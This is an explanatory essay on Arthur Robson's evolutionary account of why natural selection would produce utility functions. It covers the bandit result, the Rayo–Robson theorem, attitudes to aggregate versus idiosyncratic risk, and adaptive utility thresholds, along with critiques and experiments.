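# Arthur Robson's evolutionary derivation of utility functions and risk attitudes

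## Why natural selection would produce a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent's choices maximise the expected value of that number. Someone who takes one apple for certain over a coin toss between two apples and none behaves as if the first apple added more utility than the second. Economists use such functions to predict what people buy, how much they save and which risks they accept, and they usually take the function as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved that anyone whose choices under uncertainty obey certain axioms of consistency acts as an expected-utility maximiser. The axioms constrain the function's form but not its content, so people who value sugar, children or gambling can all satisfy them. On the standard reading, which economists call revealed preference, utility is only a compact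 description of choices, without implying that anything in the head corresponds to it.

The economist Arthur Robson derives preferences from a model of reproduction instead of assuming them, by asking which preferences would have led their holders to out-reproduce others. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) sets out the research programme, which covers why utility functions might exist, whether utility is a feeling, whether it adapts to experience, and what attitudes to time and risk an evolved creature would have. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001), published the same year, contains the main formal result on the first of these questions. Robson and Robalino (2025) restate and update the case in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. They call the axiomatic tradition "creationist", though they do not think it wrong. In their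 account, selection leads to classical expected utility for some risks and to departures from it for others.

In this work, fitness means the expected number of offspring, adjusted for their quality. "Nature" is a metaphor for natural selection as a designer who picks the agent's utility function to maximise fitness. Literally, individuals whose inherited utility functions lead to more offspring come to dominate the population. Risk is idiosyncratic when a separate draw settles it for each individual, such as whether a particular hunter finds game today, and aggregate when a single draw settles it for everyone of a type, such as a hard winter. Selection favours the type with the highest fitness when all risk is idiosyncratic, but the type with the highest long-run growth rate when there is aggregate risk.

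### Fixing actions or fixing tastes

Robson borrows the game theorist Ken Binmore's idea of treating evolution as a principal-agent problem, the economic model in which an owner must direct a better-informed manager. Nature is the owner and the individual is the manager. Unlike any employer, nature can set the manager's preferences. It can also prescribe actions directly, without using preferences.

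Robson and Robalino compare fixed behaviour with a utility function in a model of foraging. An animal divides its time among several foods and picks a place to look for each one. Each combination of food and place has some probability of success, and the animal's rate of producing offspring depends on how much of each food it brings in. If the probabilities have stayed the same for a very long time, selection can fix the best place to look for each food and the best share of time to spend on it, so the animal needs no preferences. But if the probabilities change faster than selection can follow, and the animal can observe them on the spot, any fixed pattern will soon be wrong. Selection then does better by building in the function that turns food into offspring, as a utility function, along with a drive to maximise it. The animal can use its local knowledge to make the choices that maximise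 its rate of producing offspring.

Complete freedom of choice would also be a mistake, because the animal lacks some of the information reflected in its ancestors' survival and reproduction. The advantage of a balanced diet, for example, may take many lifetimes to show. An inherited taste for variety lets the animal benefit from such a diet without having to discover its advantage.

Robson also argues that a utility function saves storage when there are many consumption bundles. Suppose an individual may meet any two of N bundles and must pick the fitter one. Storing the right answer for every pair takes N(N−1)/2 entries, while storing a utility for each bundle takes N. If each stored answer uses d units of resources, each stored utility uses c, and the machinery for comparing utilities uses a fixed C, the totals are dN(N−1)/2 and C + cN. The first grows with the square of N, so storing utilities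 uses fewer resources once N is large enough. Even with C at 1,000 and c and d both at 1, this happens from 47 bundles upward. The saving is possible because fitness is transitive. If A is fitter than B and B is fitter than C, the individual doesn't need to store the fact that A is fitter than C.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, a detailed critique of the programme, Vromen asks why a hard-wired creature would have to store its choices pair by pair. This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because the obvious alternative is a single ranked list, and a creature that consults one already has an ordinal utility function. Vromen's better objection is that the calculation treats the capacity to compare utilities as a one-off requirement, when each comparison also takes time and energy and can go wrong.

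Robson uses the chess program Deep Blue as an analogy for choices too complex to think through. The program can search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it has to score positions in which nobody has yet won. It does this by adding up values for the pieces and for features of the position, and the total corresponds to utility. The values could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, so that a rook's score reflects how much a rook tends to add to the chance of winning. A rook is valuable in chess only because it helps achieve checkmate, but a program that can't search to the end of the game plays better if it scores rooks.

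### The bandit result

The storage argument shows that a utility function takes little storage. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* shows formally what such a function can do and which one does it. The paper uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles, without knowing the odds of either, and learns only by playing. In Robson's version, each play yields a rate of consumption c, which produces offspring at an expected rate ψ(c). The number of plays is finite but very large.

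One direction of the result is that a utility function equal to ψ, together with a simple rule of thumb, suffices for evolutionary optimality whatever the two unknown gambles are. Under the rule, as Vromen describes it, the agent alternates between the gambles and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. When the difference passes a preset threshold, the agent permanently settles on the leading gamble. It never holds beliefs about probabilities. The rule works because, over many plays, the running total drifts towards the gamble with the higher average ψ. With a high threshold, the agent rarely commits to the wrong gamble, and if the horizon is long enough, experimentation takes up a negligible share of the plays.

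Conversely, any rule that chooses optimally between every possible pair of gambles must implicitly rank them by the expected value of this same utility function, ψ. Suppose ψ(c) is the square root of c, one arm always gives 4 units of food, and the other gives 0 or 9 with equal chance. The sure arm yields offspring at a rate of 2, and the risky arm at an average rate of 1.5. An agent that scored outcomes by the quantity of food would compare averages of 4 and 4.5 and settle on the wrong arm. Any score that differs from ψ by more than a choice of zero and unit leads to the wrong choice for some pair of gambles.

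Robson derives the expected utility criterion from a model that doesn't assume it. He also derives the utility function itself, which is expected offspring as a function of consumption. The result is strong because the model requires creatures to choose well among arbitrary gambles. A creature that met only three or four kinds of gamble could get by with a cruder way of scoring them.

### Why the utility is over food and not offspring

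Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring. Food is an intermediate good because it affects selection only through the offspring it helps produce. It is therefore odd that animals want food for itself, when they might instead have observed how many offspring each diet gave them and adjusted what they ate.

Robson argues that natural selection would produce a utility function because individuals have too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An agent with no initial preference tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better with probability (2/3)(2/3) = 4/9. The two tie with probability 4/9, and half the ties go to A. The agent therefore commits to A two times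 in three, and to B, the worse option, one time in three.

A type with a built-in preference for A never makes this mistake. It averages 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the type that experiments, counting only offspring born after the commitment. That is a ratio of 15 to 14 per generation, so the first type doubles its numbers relative to the second in about ten generations. More trials would reduce the errors, but a lifetime has too few births to allow them. In a steady population, an asexual parent has one offspring on average and a couple has two. An individual eats thousands of meals, however, and a utility function over food lets it learn from them while relying on its ancestors' experience for what a meal is worth.

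This argument rules out learning from one's own offspring, but it does not quite rule out a smarter creature that wants only offspring and eats because it understands that food helps it have them. The obstacle for that creature must be a lack of knowledge, which two later lines of work define precisely.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give an agent noisy signals about whether accepting an option, such as a chance to eat, will raise or lower its chance of reproductive success. The agent must apply the same updating rule to all its signals, although some kinds of signal deserve more trust than others. They show that utility for success alone is best if the agent processes its signals flawlessly, and generically only then. Otherwise, the agent reproduces more successfully if it also gets some utility from the act of eating. They expect flaws because mutation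 can easily make an urge stronger or weaker but can hardly build in a fact such as the roughly 2 per cent chance that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth. The best strength for a taste depends on the agent's errors when it is close to indifferent, because a little extra utility changes the choice only in those cases, so the average fitness value of a steak is a poor guide to how much an evolved creature should like steak.

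### The Rayo–Robson theorem

Rayo and Robson's (2012) preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divides knowledge between Nature and the agent. The agent chooses an action x, the world is in some state σ, and fitness is y = ϕ(x, σ). Neither Nature nor the agent observes σ. Nature has a signal s about what has held true over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The agent has a signal t about local conditions, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks. The best action given both signals is x\*(s, t), and Nature's problem is to find a utility function that leads the agent to choose it.

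Two easy solutions exist, and Rayo and Robson set both aside as unrealistic. If the agent knew s, utility could simply equal fitness, U = y, and the agent would work out the rest. If utility could depend in full detail on t, Nature could award 1 for x\*(s, t) and 0 for anything else, which makes the agent an automaton. They concentrate on an agent that does not know s and whose utility does not vary with t. In this case U = y generically fails. The theorem is that a simple addition repairs it:

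U(x, y, s) = y + α(x, s)

The agent's utility has one term for fitness and another for the actions themselves. The proof assumes that higher signals make higher states more likely, that fitness is strictly concave in the action, that a higher state raises the marginal return to every action, and that no action reduces the returns to another. Under these conditions, the fitness term uses the agent's information and the action term incorporates Nature's.

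With a single action the construction takes three steps. For each action z, find the local signal t(z, s) at which z would be the best choice given both signals. Next, compute the marginal fitness of z as it would appear to an agent who saw only that local signal. Then subtract this quantity, added up from 0 to x, from the agent's utility:

α(x, s) = −∫₀ˣ E( ϕₓ(z, σ) | t(z, s) ) dz

At x = x\*(s, t), the correction cancels the effect of the agent's incomplete information, so marginal expected utility is zero. Marginal expected utility is positive below x\* and negative above it, so expected utility has its unique maximum at x\*.

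The quadratic case can be done by hand. Let fitness be −(x − σ)², so that the best action is one's best estimate of σ. Let s and t be independent, normally distributed readings of σ, with no other information about it. Write λ for Nature's share of the total precision, where precision is one over the variance. Then:

- The best action is x\* = λs + (1 − λ)t.
- The local signal that would make z best is t(z, s) = (z − λs)/(1 − λ).
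- Marginal fitness at z, on that signal alone, is 2λ(z − s)/(1 − λ).
- Adding this up and changing the sign gives, apart from a constant, U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))·(x − s)².

Suppose Nature's signal has a variance of 1 and the agent's has a variance of 4, so λ = 0.8 and the weight on the second term is 4. Let s = 10 and t = 15. The optimum is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. An agent that maximised fitness using only t would choose 15. An agent with the evolved utility maximises −(x − 15)² − 4(x − 10)², up to a constant, and chooses 11. It doesn't know that s exists, but it dislikes choices far from 10. Over many such decisions its average loss is 0.8, compared with 4 for an agent that uses only t and 1 for one that always chooses s.

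Now suppose the world changes, so that t = 30 is accurate and s = 10 is out of date. With the same utility function, the agent chooses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. Its own signal has doubled, but its choice has moved by only three units. If σ is 30, the agent loses 16² = 256 units of fitness, whereas an agent that maximised fitness using t alone would lose nothing.

If the agent had known s in the first case, U = y would also have been optimal, and the agent would have picked 11 by weighing the two signals itself. The difference matters when conditions change, because an agent that holds s as a belief can drop it on learning that it no longer applies, while one that holds it as a taste may still dislike being far from 10 even after learning this. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, especially because of contraception.

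The model also predicts where tastes should be strong. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where polar bears frighten people more than rivers do, although rivers are the greater danger in total because there are so many to cross. Nature's information about large carnivores is precise, and a hiker seldom has a good reason to approach one. Whether to cross a particular river depends on local facts that the hiker can judge better. The main claim of a later version under the same title (Rayo and Robson 2013, revised April 2014) is that the strength of an evolved preference is set by the individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance rather than, as people commonly suppose, by the outcome's contribution to fitness. The later version also applies the model to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell. The database IDEAS lists Rayo and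 Robson only as a working paper.

In the theorem, the utility function still includes fitness, so the agent must be able to estimate, from t, how its actions affect its offspring. The split between the function's two terms is also not unique, because y depends on x. The theorem shows that this scheme reaches the optimum, but not that selection had to produce it. Rayo and Robson suggest that its use in place of more direct schemes may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance".

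### Heuristics and modules instead

Robson compares a creature that has a utility function and general powers of choice with an automaton that has fixed responses, and shows that the first does better when circumstances are new. Vromen objects that a design that would work is not necessarily the one that evolved. Nobody has shown that our ancestors ever competed with such automata, and Vromen considers a third design at least as plausible. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and Gerd Gigerenzer's research group on simple heuristics, hold that selection built many specialised mechanisms, including one for choosing mates, another for detecting cheats and others for avoiding predators. Each switches on when its own triggering conditions appear. Together they can produce quite flexible behaviour without any general capacity for comparing options, and they are faster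 and less prone to error on problems that recur.

Vromen has two further objections to the bandit result. First, the rule of thumb requires the agent to keep an accurate running total over a long experiment, which is demanding for a creature whose intelligence, on Robson's own chronology, evolved after its preferences. A creature with the same utility function but no memory, which stays with an arm when the last outcome satisfied it and otherwise switches, might go back and forth forever. Second, the converse holds only in the revealed-preference sense, so it does not distinguish a creature that consults utilities from one that is hard-wired to behave as if it did.

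There is some evidence against the memory objection. Robson cites an experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor in which great tits, facing a two-armed bandit with unknown odds, gave up short-term gains for information and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The objection about revealed preference is correct, and no theorem about behaviour could answer it. Robson and Robalino instead draw on neuroscience to argue that utility is "substantive", meaning that it is measurable neural activity that drives choice and does not just reflect it.

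The philosopher David Spurrett gives the best reply on modules. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he accepts that animals switch between modes such as foraging and defending territory, and that some behaviour needs no values. A sea slug, for example, refrains from eating its own eggs because a hormone it releases while laying suppresses feeding. But preferences still matter within a mode. Herring gulls discriminate among eggs to brood by size, shape, position and colour. Deciding when to switch modes also involves trade-offs, such as how much risk from a predator to accept for a given amount of food. A fixed order of priority could settle that question, but an animal that always ranked safety above food would give up any amount of food for the slightest gain in safety, and a rival that could trade one against the other would do better. Spurrett also reports recordings from neurons that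 control eye movements, in which activity before a movement varied with the relative return the animal could expect from it.

Spurrett claims only that preferences can make the selection of actions more efficient, and that they tend to be worth having when the environment is complex and the animal has many possible actions, which differ in the resources they use and the benefits they bring. Representing values also uses resources, and by Spurrett's account no organism does it comprehensively and consistently. This is enough to defend a common scale of value in the parts of life where trade-offs are frequent and circumstances keep changing, which is much less than the single function over all outcomes that economic theory normally assumes. It leaves a large share of the remaining behavior to Vromen's modules.

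## Which attitudes to risk selection favours

In the bandit result, the individual's utility function is expected offspring, ψ. This is the right function when risk is idiosyncratic, meaning independent across individuals. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that it is no longer right when risk is aggregate, meaning that everyone of a type gets the same outcome. A type that shrinks in one bad generation has fewer members to multiply in the next good one. Selection therefore makes individuals more averse to aggregate risk than to idiosyncratic risk, even when each individual faces the same odds and payoffs.

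### Computing the favoured choice

The derivation takes the same steps for any set of options:

1. Choose a function ψ(x) that gives the expected number of offspring from resources x.
2. Separate the aggregate risk from the idiosyncratic risk. The environment is in state s with probability π_s, and everyone faces the same state. Within that state, each individual receives x_k,s with probability q_k,s, independently of the others.
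3. For each state, average ψ over individuals. In a large population this average is the factor by which the type multiplies in that generation.
4. Take the logarithm of each state's factor and average over the states. This gives the long-run growth rate, and selection favours the option for which it is highest:

Σ_s π_s ln( Σ_k q_k,s ψ(x_k,s) )

The logarithm appears because growth factors multiply across generations. A type that grows by factors of 1, 3, 3 and 1 ends up nine times as large, as it would with a constant factor of √3. Within a generation, the offspring of different individuals add up, so step 3 uses an ordinary average.

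If all the risk is idiosyncratic, there is only one state and the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking. The favoured type maximises Σ q_k ψ(x_k), which is expected utility with ψ as the utility function. It is indifferent between two offspring for certain and an even chance of one or three, so any risk aversion over food must come from the curvature of ψ. Suppose ψ(x) is the square root of x, and a gamble gives 1 or 9 units of food at even odds. The gamble yields one or three offspring, two on average, which is what 4 units of food would yield for certain. Selection therefore favours taking any sure amount above 4 over the gamble, even though the gamble averages 5. Where ψ curves upward, selection favours gambling. For example, an animal that can't breed on less than 6 units does better with the gamble than with a sure 4.

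Now suppose a single draw decides the outcome for the whole type. The type triples in good generations and stays the same size in bad ones, so its long-run growth factor is √3, or about 1.73. Three units of food for certain would produce the same growth. The individual should therefore give up 1 unit of average food to avoid the idiosyncratic gamble and 2 units to avoid the aggregate one. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) gives the general coefficients of absolute risk aversion, which are the usual −ψ″/ψ′ for idiosyncratic risk and −ψ″/ψ′ + ψ′/ψ for aggregate risk.

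The difference can be large enough to favour a gamble with worse payoffs. Suppose one type faces an aggregate gamble of 1 or 3 offspring at even odds, and another faces an idiosyncratic gamble of 0.9 or 2.9, also at even odds. The idiosyncratic gamble pays 0.1 less whether the individual wins or loses, so the aggregate gamble first-order stochastically dominates it. Yet the idiosyncratic type grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation, against a long-run factor of 1.73 for the aggregate type. If both start at the same size, the idiosyncratic type is about 613 times larger after ten generations. The aggregate type is 243 times larger if five of those generations are good, and it has a 38 per cent chance of being ahead. After a hundred generations that chance is about 4 per cent. The aggregate type's expected size is larger throughout, since it doubles every generation, but a few very lucky histories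 account for most of that expectation.

The criterion ignores extinction and crowding. A type with a higher growth rate might also be more likely to die out while its numbers are small. In Robson's 1996 model, each type occasionally mutates into the other, so they survive or vanish together, and the faster-growing type still comes to dominate. Populations also cannot grow for ever, and Robson and Samuelson point out that the results apply only if the ranking of growth rates is the same near the environment's carrying capacity, the largest population it can support.

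### Why randomising can win

When a type faces aggregate risk, it can do better if its members make different choices. Robson illustrates this by simplifying an example from the economist Theodore Bergstrom. Squirrels must decide in autumn how many nuts to store. Gathering enough for a long winter is dangerous, and only half the squirrels that try it survive the autumn. Three quarters of those that gather only enough for a short winter survive the autumn, but they all die if the winter is long. Suppose one winter in ten is long. The table compares the two pure strategies with a type whose members each store for a long winter with probability 0.3.

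| Strategy | Survival, short winter | Survival, long winter | Average survival | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always store for a short winter | 0.75 | 0 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Always store for a long winter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Store for a long winter with probability 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Always storing for a short winter gives the best average survival, but the first long winter kills every squirrel of that type. If every survivor leaves two squirrels the following year, the type that always stores for a long winter stays the same size, while the randomising type grows by about 16 per cent a year. The best probability of storing for a long winter is three times the probability of having one, up to a maximum of 1, at which every squirrel stores for a long winter.

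The randomising has to happen within each generation of a single type. Two separate types that bred true, one cautious and one careless, would not have the same advantage, because the first long winter would leave only the cautious one. The advantage also depends on the squirrels not knowing which winter is coming. If they could tell in autumn, they would store accordingly, and their long-run factor would be 0.72.

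### Continuous time and age

The contrast between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk in Robson's model depends on its having separate generations. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) let births and deaths happen continuously. They find that when the environment changes the birth and death rates, selection favours the same attitude to both kinds of risk. Their basic model has no age structure, so a newborn can breed immediately.

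Immediate breeding matters because, when the whole population shares a good spell, offspring born early in the spell also breed during it. If only the parent is lucky, its offspring's luck is drawn separately. The extra compounding in shared good times exactly offsets what the population loses in shared bad times.

Robson and Samuelson argue that the two results are consistent because they compare the same gamble with different riskless alternatives. Growing by a factor of 1 or 3 is the same as growing for one period at a continuous rate of 0 or 1.10. The factors average 2, and the aggregate gamble does worse than that. The rates average 0.55, equivalent to a factor of 1.73, which the aggregate gamble matches exactly. The right comparison depends on what an individual would get when facing the same risk independently of others, and so on the species' life cycle.

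Most animals have to mature before they can breed, and Robson and Samuelson show that this delay brings the contrast back. In their simplest case, fertility is zero up to age M and constant afterwards, and everyone of breeding age shares the shocks to it. They assume that conditions change rarely, so the population has time to settle into each new state. The coefficient of relative risk aversion towards these shocks is then

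(λM/(1 + λM)) · ((2 + λM)/(1 + λM))

where λ is the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate. The coefficient is 0 if breeding starts at birth, as in Robatto and Szentes's model, and approaches 1, the value for Robson's logarithm, as the delay lengthens. With maturity at 15 and one daughter every ten years, λ is 0.048 and the coefficient is 0.66. For a species that matures as slowly as humans do, the model with separate generations is therefore the better approximation.

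Age structure doesn't always make aggregate risk worse. Robson and Samuelson find that small, rare shocks to fertility at a single age raise long-run growth if that age is young and lower it if that age is old. In the simplest case, the cutoff is the average age of the population. This happens because faster growth increases the proportion of young individuals, so a rise in their fertility applies to a larger group. Aggregate shocks to the mortality rate raise growth whatever age they affect. But in an example with two ages, they find that variation in the probability of survival lowers growth while variation in the mortality rate raises it, so anyone using these results has to specify which quantity varies.

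Robatto and Szentes argue in an appendix that aggregate risk is neutral in a more general sense, whatever the age structure. Robson and Samuelson trace the disagreement to the average used as the riskless benchmark. Robson and Samuelson average income over its own distribution, while Robatto and Szentes's condition implies an average that also depends on the age distribution, which the shocks alter. Robson and Samuelson's benchmark seems more natural for a choice between a risky income and a fixed one, because it is the fixed income the individual could actually have. Robatto and Szentes also find less tolerance of aggregate risk when the risk is a natural disaster that instantly reduces the population.

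If extra income raises fertility in proportion and does not affect mortality, Robson and Samuelson's model predicts that young adults should seek aggregate income risk and older adults should avoid it. They suggest this might help explain why people leave the stock market as they age. Of the studies they cite, one finds that willingness to take risks declines with age, but another finds no gradual fall in the share of savings held in stocks, only some tendency to leave the market entirely around the time people withdraw their money or buy annuities.

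### Small populations

Robson's result that selection favours neutrality towards idiosyncratic risk over offspring relies on a large population, in which individual luck averages out. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), Hintze, Olson and colleagues simulated the evolution of strategies for choosing between gambles with the same average payoff. Risk aversion evolved only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on fitness, and only in populations of fewer than about 1,000 or in larger ones divided into groups of about 150.

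Population size can affect whether selection disfavours a gamble that leaves the average number of offspring unchanged. Suppose one individual has one or three offspring at even odds and its only rival always has two. The individual's share of the next generation is 1/3 or 3/5, which averages 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it also always had two. Against 999 such rivals, the expected loss is only 0.025 per cent of its share. This mechanism differs from Robson's because the luck is entirely the individual's own, and the effect fades as the population grows.

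Ancestral humans may well have met the condition on size, since Robson and Robalino put typical hunter-gatherer groups at around 30 people. If so, they would have evolved some aversion to idiosyncratic gambles over offspring, in addition to any that came from the curvature of ψ. Evidence that people dislike risk in general therefore can't confirm Robson's account, whose distinctive prediction is that they dislike aggregate risk more than idiosyncratic risk.

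### Whether the result breaks with expected utility

Robson concluded that the growth-rate criterion violates the expected utility theorem. An agent that maximises expected utility over its own offspring must be indifferent between two gambles that give it the same numbers with the same probabilities, but the favoured type cares whether others share its draw. The squirrels also violate the theorem, because the randomising type does strictly better than either pure type. The expected utility of a coin toss between two options always lies between the utilities of the options, so no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer the toss to both.

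In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Sinn (2003) argues instead that selection produces agents who maximise the expected logarithm and so obey the theorem. This is correct if all the risk is aggregate, because the criterion reduces to Σ π_s ln ψ(x_s), which is expected utility with ln ψ as the utility function. If all the risk is idiosyncratic, the criterion is expected utility with ψ as the utility function. But when an agent faces both kinds of risk, no single function of its own offspring gives the right ranking.

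The economist Philip Curry's solution, in a 2001 paper that Robson and Robalino describe, is to change what the utility is about. Each individual maximises its expected number of offspring divided by the average number that the rest of the population has. Offspring born in a bad year then count for more, because they make up a larger share of the next generation. The squirrels show how this works. When 30 per cent of them store for a long winter, 15 per cent of the population survives a long winter and 67.5 per cent a short one. The expected relative success of each choice is:

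- Storing for a long winter: 0.1 × (0.5/0.15) + 0.9 × (0.5/0.675) = 1.
- Storing for a short winter: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.75/0.675) = 1.

Each squirrel is indifferent, so it can randomise without violating expected utility. If half the population stored for a long winter, the same calculation would give 0.92 for storing and 1.08 for not storing, so individuals would do better by storing less. The calculation gives the best choice for the type only when the rest of the population is already at the best mix, so it can't replace the growth-rate criterion for finding that mix.

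Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, keep utility over the individual's own offspring but let individuals differ in risk aversion. Suppose everyone can choose between the aggregate gamble of 1 or 3 offspring and a sure 1.9. Growth is fastest, at a factor of 1.91, if about 19 per cent of the population gambles. A population with varied risk aversion can produce this split without anyone tossing a coin, because the least risk-averse take the gamble and the others don't. In Heller and Nehama's approximately optimal population, coefficients of relative risk aversion are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Everyone with a coefficient below about 0.37 then gambles, which is also about 19 per cent. As with the squirrels, each generation has to recreate the mix, or a run of good or bad years would shift it.

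These representations lead to the same choices at the optimum. Whether selection favours expected utility therefore depends on whether the theorist allows the utility function to include other people's offspring, or to differ between individuals. Robson's claim holds for a uniform population whose members care only about their own offspring, the case closest to the selfish agent of standard economics. Curry's version differs empirically because it makes everyone's preferences interdependent, so that an individual would rather win when others lose than when others also win.

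### The box-stacking experiment

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested for this interdependence in a 2024 working paper, which Robson and Robalino summarise. They adapted a task from *The "bomb" risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013), in which subjects decide how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one of the 100 contains a bomb and that they earn nothing if they collect it. In Oprea and Robalino's version, a subject stacks up to 50 boxes and a laser then fires at a random height. If it misses the stack, the subject earns a fixed amount per box, and if it hits, the subject earns nothing. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, and a lower stack indicates risk aversion.

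Every subject did the task alone and then in one of three social versions, each with 30 other subjects. The odds and payoffs for each choice stayed the same, so a subject who cared only about their own earnings would have stacked the same number of boxes each time.

- In LEAD, the subject's choice also set the height of the other 30 stacks, and one laser fired at all of them. Subjects took less risk than they did alone.
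- In POS, the subject saw 30 stacks that others had chosen and picked a height for her own stack only. The same laser fired at all of them, so she tended to lose when the others lost. Subjects again took less risk than they did alone.
- In NEG, the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so a laser that hit it tended to miss the others. Subjects took slightly more risk than they did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

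A dislike of gambling with other people's money could explain the caution in LEAD, but not in POS, where subjects had no effect on anyone else's pay. Subjects in POS were probably not just copying the stacks they could see, because the same stacks were visible in NEG and produced no extra caution. Aversion to correlation also predicts that subjects take more risk in NEG than when they choose alone, but the experiment found no reliable sign of that.

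The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone. Robson and Robalino fit the choices with a utility function x^r, where a lower r means more risk aversion. They estimated an average r of 0.738 when subjects were alone and 0.0118 lower in LEAD, and they describe this drop as statistically significant and comparable to the difference between men and women. But a drop of 0.0118 would lower the optimal number of boxes by only about a fifth of a box. That seems too small for the comparison, so the figure of 0.0118 may be a misprint.

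The experiment is evidence that people care about more than the odds of their own payoffs, but it is much weaker evidence about why. Thirty people in a laboratory are far too few to affect the growth of a population, so the evolutionary explanation requires also assuming that a rule suited to large groups carries over to small ones. Anyone who wants to come out ahead of others would also value a win more when others lose, whether that desire is inherited or learned. People could also learn from experience that a loss is worse when their neighbours suffer it too, because those neighbours cannot help them.

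Robson and Samuelson suggest that the well-known fear of risks outside one's control might be an evolved aversion to aggregate risk, with lack of control serving as a cue for it. This is a poor cue, since lightning is beyond anyone's control but usually strikes people separately. Age offers a sharper test, because the age-structured models predict that attitudes to correlated outcomes change over a lifetime, and in some cases reverse. Neither a general desire to come out ahead nor the value of helpful neighbours obviously implies this pattern. Robson and Robalino call for experiments on these age effects.

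## Why utility adapts to circumstances

The bandit result determines the utility function, ψ, up to the choice of zero and unit, but assumes that the agent can detect any difference in utility, however small. If the agent can only distinguish outcomes coarsely, Nature must also allocate this limited precision. The best allocation depends on which outcomes the agent currently faces, so utility should shift when those outcomes change.

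Robson compares utility to a voltmeter. If the user sets the range too high, the needle doesn't move, and if the range is too low, the needle jumps to the top. The user must roughly know the voltage first to get an accurate reading. Animals seem to recalibrate in this way. In a 1949 experiment that Robson cites, David Zeaman trained rats to run for a small reward and then switched them to a large one. They ran faster than rats that had received the large reward all along. Rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had only received the small one.

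### The threshold model

Suppose an agent meets two options whose values are independent draws from the same distribution F, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sees only whether each value lies above or below a threshold x. If the two values fall on opposite sides, it picks the better option. If they fall on the same side, it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. The chance of an error is

½F(x)² + ½(1 − F(x))²

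This is smallest when F(x) = ½, so the threshold belongs at the median, where the agent errs 25 per cent of the time.

N thresholds create N + 1 intervals, and the agent can choose wrongly only when both values fall in the same interval. The chance of an error is half the sum of the squared probabilities of the intervals, which is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely. The nth threshold should therefore be where F(xₙ) = n/(N + 1), which reduces the chance of an error to 1/(2(N + 1)). With nine thresholds, the best positions are the deciles, and the error rate is 5 per cent.

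The utility of an outcome is the share of thresholds that lie below it. As the number of thresholds grows, this share approaches the outcome's percentile rank, so utility is steepest where outcomes are most common. If most outcomes are near the middle of the range, the curve is S-shaped.

Suppose the environment improves, so that the chance of an outcome below x, which was x when outcomes were uniform, becomes x⁵. Only 3 per cent of outcomes now fall below the old threshold of 0.5. Both options are usually above it, so the agent errs about 47 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Moving the threshold to the new median, about 0.87, brings the error rate back to 25 per cent. An agent with nine thresholds makes fewer errors, but its error rate still rises from 5 to about 14 per cent until the thresholds move.

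The model covers choices between outcomes that are already settled, so its utility curve does not directly describe attitudes to risk. After the change, a sure 0.8 has a utility of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, while an even chance of 0.5 or 1 has an expected utility of 0.52. An agent that maximised expected percentile rank would take the gamble, although it averages only 0.75. That is the wrong choice if these values are fitness and the risk is idiosyncratic. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 model by Netzer, Robson and colleagues that helps to reconcile the two results. An agent that takes many noisy readings of each possible outcome, and understands how the outcomes are related, chooses in a risk-neutral way whatever the shape of its perception. The shape affects its choices only if it misunderstands the gamble, for example by treating two different outcomes as one.

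### How the thresholds could move

A useful adjustment rule must not require knowledge of the outcome distribution F. In *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) propose a rule that uses only the interval in which each outcome lands. The thresholds on either side of that interval each move inward by a small step ε, except that the ends of the whole scale stay fixed and no two thresholds may coincide.

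Each threshold then moves down after an outcome in the interval below it and up after an outcome in the interval above. It stops drifting only when outcomes are equally likely to fall in either interval, which is the condition for minimising errors. Robson and colleagues prove that, as ε shrinks, the thresholds converge to the optimal positions for any continuous F. With two thresholds, this is the only rule in a class of similarly simple ones that reaches the optimum in the long run.

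Large steps let the thresholds adapt quickly but leave them jittering, while small steps make them precise but slow to adapt. Robson and colleagues suggest that adaptation should be faster where circumstances change often, so people might take years to get used to a new town but adjust quickly to the stakes in a poker game.

They simulate the change from x to x⁵ with nine thresholds and a step of 0.0005, switching after 20,000 of 100,000 periods. If the thresholds stayed at their old positions, average utility would rise from 0.5 to about 0.87. In the simulation, average utility jumps and then sinks back to its original level, although the improvement in outcomes is permanent. Psychologists call this pattern the hedonic treadmill. An outcome of 0.5, which used to be average, ends up below the lowest threshold.

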